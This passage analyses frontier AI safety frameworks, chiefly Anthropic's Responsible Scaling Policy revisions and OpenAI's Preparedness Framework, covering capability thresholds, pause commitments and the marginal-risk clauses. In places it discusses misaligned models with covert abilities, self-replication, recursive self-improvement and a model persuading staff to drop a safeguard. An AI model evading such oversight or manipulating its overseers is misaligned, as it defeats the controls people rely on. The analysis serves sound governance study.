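# Safety thresholds and the pace of AI development: can frontier developers keep both?

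## What is a safety threshold, and why does faster progress strain it?

A safety threshold describes a dangerous ability that an AI model might develop and specifies what the developer must do once the model has it. The ability might be helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained, publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to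 require such frameworks by law, though the companies still write their own thresholds.

Faster progress strains these rules because a threshold marks a level of ability, while the safeguards it requires take months to build and test. If models improve faster but the safeguard work does not speed up, a model reaches the threshold before its safeguards are ready.

### How a model is made, and where a rule can stop the work

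A frontier model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers also train for alignment, which means getting the model to behave as they intend and stay responsive to human oversight.

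Staff then use the model before customers do. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for research, whether or not the company ever releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses the term more narrowly. There, "research" covers work in closed computing environments, and internal deployment begins when employees take the model outside them for everyday work. At that point the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Release, or external deployment, opens the model to outside users, some of whom will try to make it do harm.

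A rule can stop the work at any of these points. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. The article also says that some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, came out later because OpenAI had not yet met its own standards for them. A company can also stop in the middle of training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

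The choice of stopping point strongly affects the pace of development. A rule that applies only at release protects the public from misuse of the new model, but employees can still use that model to build its successor. A rule that applies during training slows the growth of ability, but it is harder to write. There is no finished model to test at the start of a run, so the company has to rely on forecasts or on tests of partly trained versions.

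### The if-then form, step by step

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company must apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a given level of ability. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as security against theft of its weights, filters against misuse, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same form, with two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

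The "if" is a capability threshold. OpenAI classes a model as High in this area if it gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. The comparison is fixed at a past date because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, its models could become dangerous through a series of small steps, none of which looked large.

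OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on every model that the framework covers, and sets in advance the score that would indicate a model may have reached the threshold. The biological tests cover the making of a weapon from idea to release, including practical matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The scores go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower, deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

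If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have matching security controls while it develops the model, and protections against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. It can argue for those protections by showing that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch those who do before they cause unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

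Such a report is related to the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed applying it during training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that is harder to foresee than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

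OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides. Leadership appoints the group's members, and the group cannot block a decision by withholding its view. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

The framework bars OpenAI from releasing the model until the safeguards are ready. The advisory group can ask for more evidence, stronger safeguards, or a narrower release, and it aims to recommend the option that least disrupts the company's plans while still addressing the risk. Training can continue unless the model reaches the Critical level, at which point OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Other developers have made similar commitments, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research organization METR, lists conditions for halting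 development among the features their policies share.

### The threshold, the safeguards and the promise to wait

A company that says it has kept to its framework could mean that it has not moved the threshold, that the safeguards attached to the threshold are as strong as before, or that it did not go ahead until those safeguards were in place. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

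Rewording a threshold can change which models meet it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Eight months later, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described the same level as the ability to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to assist meaningfully with complex intrusions. A model could assist with an intrusion long before it could automate one, so the two descriptions may not cover the same models. The later wording seems, if anything, stricter on the company, but a looser wording would be just as easy to introduce and just as hard for an outsider to notice.

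The safeguards can weaken while the threshold stays the same, because OpenAI's standard is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework doesn't quantify that phrase. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards give almost no level of assurance and concludes that the document is not much of a commitment. Judging by the text, the objection is fair. OpenAI does set a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard, but chooses it case by case, so two releases at the same High level could meet quite different standards.

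The promise to wait makes the other two binding. Anthropic hoped that requiring safeguards before launch would push its staff to build them sooner. It reports that this worked, and that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content to meet its rules on chemical and biological weapons. A company can drop the promise and still publish the rest. Anthropic's 2026 revision still matches abilities to safeguards, but as a recommendation for the whole industry, separate from the measures the company plans to take whatever others do.

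### The timing problem

Suppose a company's best models are 12 units of ability short of a threshold, and today the company starts building the safeguards for that threshold, a job that takes nine months. If its models improve by one unit a month, they will reach the threshold in twelve months, three months after the safeguards are ready. If they improve by two units a month, they will reach it in six months, three months before the safeguards are ready, even though the company hasn't changed the rule or neglected the safeguards.

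The company then has four options. It can start building the safeguards earlier, which in the faster case means when its models are still 18 units short of the threshold. It can slow down, either by holding progress to one and a third units a month or by stopping at the threshold for three months. It can weaken the requirement, either by accepting safeguards that take six months to build or by redefining the threshold so that the new model falls below it. Or it can go ahead without the safeguards.

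Starting earlier is the easiest of these options, and OpenAI's framework includes it. The company begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. But it must then design protections for models it has not seen. In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

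OpenAI faced this problem in cybersecurity. Its GPT-5 model scored 27% in August 2025 on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a computer system to find hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level. The scores do not show how far either model was from that threshold, and part of the increase may be because the second model was a coding specialist. But when scores can rise 49 percentage points in three months, a safeguard that takes nine months may not be ready in time. In August 2026, based on a few days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

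Faster progress also makes risk harder to measure. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In the invented example, by the end of a six-month study, the model being studied would be six units behind the newest one at the slower pace and 12 units behind at the faster pace. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite its uncertainty, a cautious response that requires having those safeguards ready.

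### Why automated AI research blurs the date

So far the example has assumed a steady pace. Automated AI research undermines that assumption. AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems, so a better model speeds up the research and the next model arrives sooner. If each generation speeds up the next in this way, the process is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI gave this risk its own category in 2025 because it could cause rapid acceleration that is hard to track.

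The table extends the invented example. All the safeguards still take nine months.

| Pace of improvement (invented) | Months until the threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One unit every month | 12 | 3 months early |
| Two units every month | 6 | 3 months late |
| One unit in the first month, then 5% faster each month | about 9.6 | just in time |
| One unit in the first month, then 20% faster each month | about 6.7 | more than 2 months late |

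In the last two rows, the models have gained 2.05 and 2.20 units after two months, a gap that no existing test of dangerous ability could reliably detect. Yet only one of the two companies will have its safeguards ready on time. Much of the period for building them will have passed before the difference is clear.

Progress may not accelerate, because large experiments need computing power and time, which more ideas alone do not provide. The nine months could also shrink, since OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. The outcome depends on whether automation speeds up safeguards as much as it speeds up models. That seems more likely for writing and testing software defenses than for laboratory trials or monitoring how a model behaves over months of use.

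OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement reflect the difficulty. A model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two signs of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. At OpenAI's example pace of a new generation every four weeks, about three generations could pass in a quarter before the company confirmed that sign. The other sign, an AI research scientist of superhuman ability, should give earlier warning but requires more judgment. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The only specific safeguard that the 2025 framework lists for the High level is tighter security.

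## What does Anthropic's policy now promise about slowing down?

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and both depend on what its competitors do. In every other case, Anthropic keeps the right to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. This version took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be the latest. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

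### The pause rule and its early revisions

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, describe the policy's central rule in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. In the invented example above, the company would have stopped at the threshold for the three months until its safeguards were ready.

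A company can stop in time only if it knows that a model is nearing the threshold, so Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase. The tests were meant to give a warning while reaching the threshold would still take six times the model's effective compute. Because the next tests would come after a fourfold increase at most, a model that had just passed should not have been able to cross the threshold before then.

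The rule had a narrow exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic could also change the policy, and in the 2023 announcement, reprinted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, it described its commitments as a "current best guess." The board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors.

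Version 2.0, of October 15, 2024, kept the pause rule but loosened many of the rules around it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, admitting that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late and concluding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had triggered stricter safeguards under the first version, now triggered only further tests and faster preparation.

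Some of the 2024 changes required more of the company. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. It also stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and required itself to show that each model was still far enough from every threshold, though it gave no number for how far.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Anthropic left this change out of the changelog's list of notable revisions, although it allowed ordinary competition to trigger an exception previously meant for emergencies.

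Version 2.1 of the policy (March 31, 2025) added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise had required the company to plan one level ahead, which is the easiest way to avoid late safeguards. Anthropic announced the new promise on its public updates page but did not mention that it had withdrawn the old one.

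Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025 and changed one footnote. The only insiders the ASL-3 security standard had not required Anthropic to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is likelier to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the model's filters) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The argument has some force, although a thief who published the weights would also put an unguarded model in many hands. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards and first had to meet it.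 It is not known whether Anthropic could have met the wider standard.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The pause rule survived all these revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that language.

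In its place, Anthropic set out its own plans for each threshold alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The two can differ widely, as they do for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require about Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, which is enough to protect the weights from theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic itself plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses of the model.

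In its recommendations for automated AI research, Anthropic says a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive records of AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behavior by insiders. It says it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

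According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it might lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They stress that the company has not lowered any safeguard already in place, but it now promises less for later models. When a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic no longer has to produce an affirmative case explaining how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

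Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic does not have to delay anything if it misses one. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short, and it must discuss missed goals in its next Risk Report.

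The Roadmap has produced some results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the combined participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It expressed "moderate confidence" in the goal and set a deadline of January 1, 2027. It finished in October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run from April to September, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). So a goal without legal or contractual force can still lead to results. But this kind of work is unusually well suited to automation, and Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

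Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all of its released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, the company estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and discusses whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case on misaligned models into eight claims of varying strength. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. A less reassuring one is that Anthropic's defenses are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from severe misalignment it has failed to notice.

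Under the old rule, a finding of unacceptable risk led to a pause. Anthropic can now report the same finding in a Risk Report and still conclude that it should go ahead. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would attract nearly as much attention as a pause, which would have been a costly and therefore credible sign that the company believed its own warnings.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since rewriting it. The changes in the table come from the policy's changelog and from a comparison of version 3.4 with version 3.0.

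| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Clarified or redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | Anthropic seeks internal feedback on Risk Reports, but no longer promises separate internal reviewers | | Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it; definition of the automated research threshold |
| 3.2 (April 29, 2026) | | The Trust can request outside review of a Risk Report, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings | |
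| 3.3 (May 26, 2026) | | | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; rules for reporting on single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; a report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Definition of the automated research threshold; several outside reviewers may divide a report between them |

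The Trust gained the most from these revisions. It can now bring in outside experts against management's wishes, but neither the Trust nor the experts can order a delay.

### The three scenarios of Appendix A

The promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they depend on the definition of "highly capable." A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

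In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The scenario applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. For example, if it were four months ahead and its safeguards were nine months from ready, it would wait at most about four months and could then go ahead with the safeguards still five months away.

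Anthropic's promise under "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of them can't, the promise doesn't apply. When it does apply, Anthropic promises that, for its own highly capable models, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it can. The delay continues even if Anthropic's lead shrinks.

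"General upleveling" applies to models of any ability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own equivalent, and could adopt that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to reach the same standard. It does not promise to delay in the meantime.

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" in an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If "soon" means a few months, Anthropic will seldom have the lead its policy requires. Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because both promises require clear or strong evidence about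 rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgment.

The appendix may already be relevant. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, since the filing is about the direction of research and the earlier statement is about a single model. The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario also covers a model that the company will develop imminently, so the filing could satisfy half of the scenario's conditions, but the evidence about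 competitors would still be missing.

Anthropic has recently slowed down more than these promises appear to require. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive described voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time." It delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, and it plans a trial waiting period before it uses new frontier models for research on their successors. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Until these steps are in the policy, Anthropic can reverse them without amending it or asking the board and the Trust.

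### When Anthropic may argue that others are just as dangerous

Anthropic's policy permits arguments from marginal risk, with extra conditions. In such an argument, a developer defends going ahead despite a high level of danger on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Trust. If a marginal risk argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward," the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

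If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry's systems to be high and relies even partly on the marginal risk argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe there any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is a real check, since the Trust has no financial interest in the answer. But the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so an executive who would otherwise approve the report may decide whether the argument played a "major" role. The Trust's approval also applies to a report that appears a few times a year, and Anthropic does not say whether a model launched between reports has to wait for that approval.

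### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

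Anthropic added that three things had gone differently from what it hoped in 2023: its tests had been ambiguous, which weakened its case for action by others; governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth; and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND says its Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would betray the policy's intent.

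Many people took the rewrite as a broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the pause rule, and that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the rule.

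Well before the rewrite, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust* argued that Anthropic's policy did not strictly require a pause, that the company would probably not pause in practice, and that the way the policy was presented had therefore misled people. If the commenter was right, Anthropic broke less of a promise in 2026 than its audience thought, but it had let them misunderstand the policy for more than two years.

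Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts part of this. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he grants that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He told critics that he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of risk management to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He had hoped that voluntary rules would lead to regulation. He wrote that political will for slowing AI down has fallen well short of his hopes, though he does not consider the matter settled.

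Another argument for the new policy is that the old rule was rigid and had begun to distort judgment. Anthropic found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. The old rule distorted judgment by giving the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

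The earlier versions of the policy partly support both sides. Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy from the beginning, and Karnofsky is right that the procedure for withdrawing the commitment had been public all along. But the warning about careless competitors fits version 2.0 much better than version 1.0, whose only exception was for an emergency close to global catastrophe. Anthropic did not use the wider exception in 2026. The critics are right that it instead removed the pause rule before circumstances forced it to. As late as July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen."

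Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more favorable on closer reading. They set out three choices. Anthropic could have kept the pause rule, obeyed it and fallen behind. It could have kept the rule and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the rule and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

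The argument against using the old exception also applies to the new policy. Anthropic can still go ahead by arguing that its models add little risk, and it has the same reason to overstate its case. The new policy does improve on the old one by requiring the company to make this argument in writing and, when the decision depends on it, to persuade the board and the Trust. Anthropic could have added those requirements to the old exception and kept the pause rule as the default.

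Williams and Freund also worry that companies which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps of their own. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. They say the company is still largely "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

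They also thought Anthropic was doing too little to push for regulation, given that it had blamed its retreat on the lack of regulation. Anthropic has since become more insistent about the need for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company argues that transparency laws are no longer enough and that governments must play a larger role. In November 2026 Amodei called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The proposed law is close to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every developer.

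## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers promise?

OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases models it rates High or further develops models it rates Critical. However, it may relax its requirements if a rival acts recklessly. Google DeepMind says only that it may pause development. Meta promises to stop in one narrowly defined case, and xAI's rules mainly concern release.

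### OpenAI's rules in 2023 and 2025

The December 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model on the same tests twice, first without protections and then with them. It could release a model only if the score with protections was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. A model with a High level of dangerous ability could therefore still reach customers if protections lowered its score to Medium or below. Restricting the model to trusted users could count as a protection.

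OpenAI committed to having enough protections ready by the time a model reached the Critical level. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. Work that made the model safer could continue during a halt.

In April 2025 OpenAI abandoned the second score, calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun ability tests on a model with safeguards. Such tests are probably flawed because a model trained to refuse will do badly on them even if a jailbreak would restore the ability. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and asks whether the remaining risk is small enough. A model at the High level in cybersecurity now needs safeguards against its own misbehavior, as well as security and misuse protections, before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

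At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Under its table of thresholds, it must halt development "until we have specified" adequate safeguards. Read alone, that wording would let OpenAI resume work after writing a standard but before meeting it. Other passages require working safeguards during development, so the stricter reading is fairer. But as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical models.

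OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity and judged the model's safeguards under the existing framework.

The 2025 version also changed which abilities count as Critical.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with no training make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High |
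| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help | Critical if the model can do it across all software projects | Critical if it can do it in many well-defended, critical systems |
| Doing AI research without human help | Critical, for example if the model finds and confirms a way to double computing efficiency | Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast for several months |
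| Surviving and copying itself with little instruction | Critical | No threshold; OpenAI studies the risk |
| Persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | Outside the framework |

The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach, which made that rule stricter. The other four changes each removed or narrowed a reason to halt development. The change to the rule on AI research may matter most for the pace of progress. A model that worked unsupervised at the level of a competent human researcher could have triggered a halt under the 2023 wording, but would not necessarily do so under the current one.

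OpenAI narrowed its list of tracked dangers to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

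The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also quotes o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing." The objection is strongest at the top of the old scale, because a ban on campaigning addresses misuse by customers but offers little protection if the model can persuade OpenAI's own staff to drop a safeguard.

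In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz also regrets the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which he considers a useful scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was. OpenAI had already said that those levels played no part in running the framework. It could release models at either level, so dropping them removed no restriction, but outsiders lost a simple sign that a model was moving toward High.

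Some less prominent changes affect how early OpenAI would notice a problem. In 2023 it planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under the 2025 text it tests every covered model before deployment, but tests a checkpoint during development only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. It had also promised independent audits of its test results, but now brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. It replaced yearly safety drills with continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

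OpenAI explains that it had begun to release better models more often, sometimes without much new training, and needed automated tests that could keep up. Automated tests are a sensible response to faster releases, but they do less to address dangers before release, when employees or automated systems are already using the model.

### Who advises OpenAI and who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. That person can also accept any risk that remains after safeguards, so OpenAI has no separate procedure for exceptions. The group's members serve one-year terms, and its chair settles disagreements. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports.

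The board was slightly more involved under the 2023 rules. Leadership was to consult it when appointing the advisory group, and the board would receive relevant documents without having to ask. A Preparedness team was to run the tests and send a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. The 2025 framework mentions neither the consultation nor the monthly report.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists. Either way, the company has kept the advisory group, whose judgments depend on the quality of the evidence it receives.

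OpenAI also amends the framework the same way it makes decisions under it. The advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides, so leadership can change a rule it finds inconvenient unless the board steps in. Anthropic, by contrast, needs its board's approval to amend its framework.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is reckless

OpenAI's 2025 framework added a clause on marginal risk. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another frontier developer builds or releases a model that is High or Critical for that danger by OpenAI's definitions, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a rival could greatly raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it.

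OpenAI must meet four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that its change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Confirmation is hard when a rival keeps its model private, because OpenAI would have to learn about both an unreleased system and its protections. It is much easier for open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI could test such a model itself and remove any refusals. The clause is therefore easiest to use against open-weight developers, several of which are only months behind the frontier. OpenAI does not need any outsider to agree with its finding.

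The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and that a rival's unguarded model raises it to 5%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and added 0.3 percentage points, it would increase the original risk by 30% but the new risk by only 6%. It could call the 6% increase too small to be meaningful. Five developers that each reasoned this way would together add 1.5 percentage points, more than the original risk.

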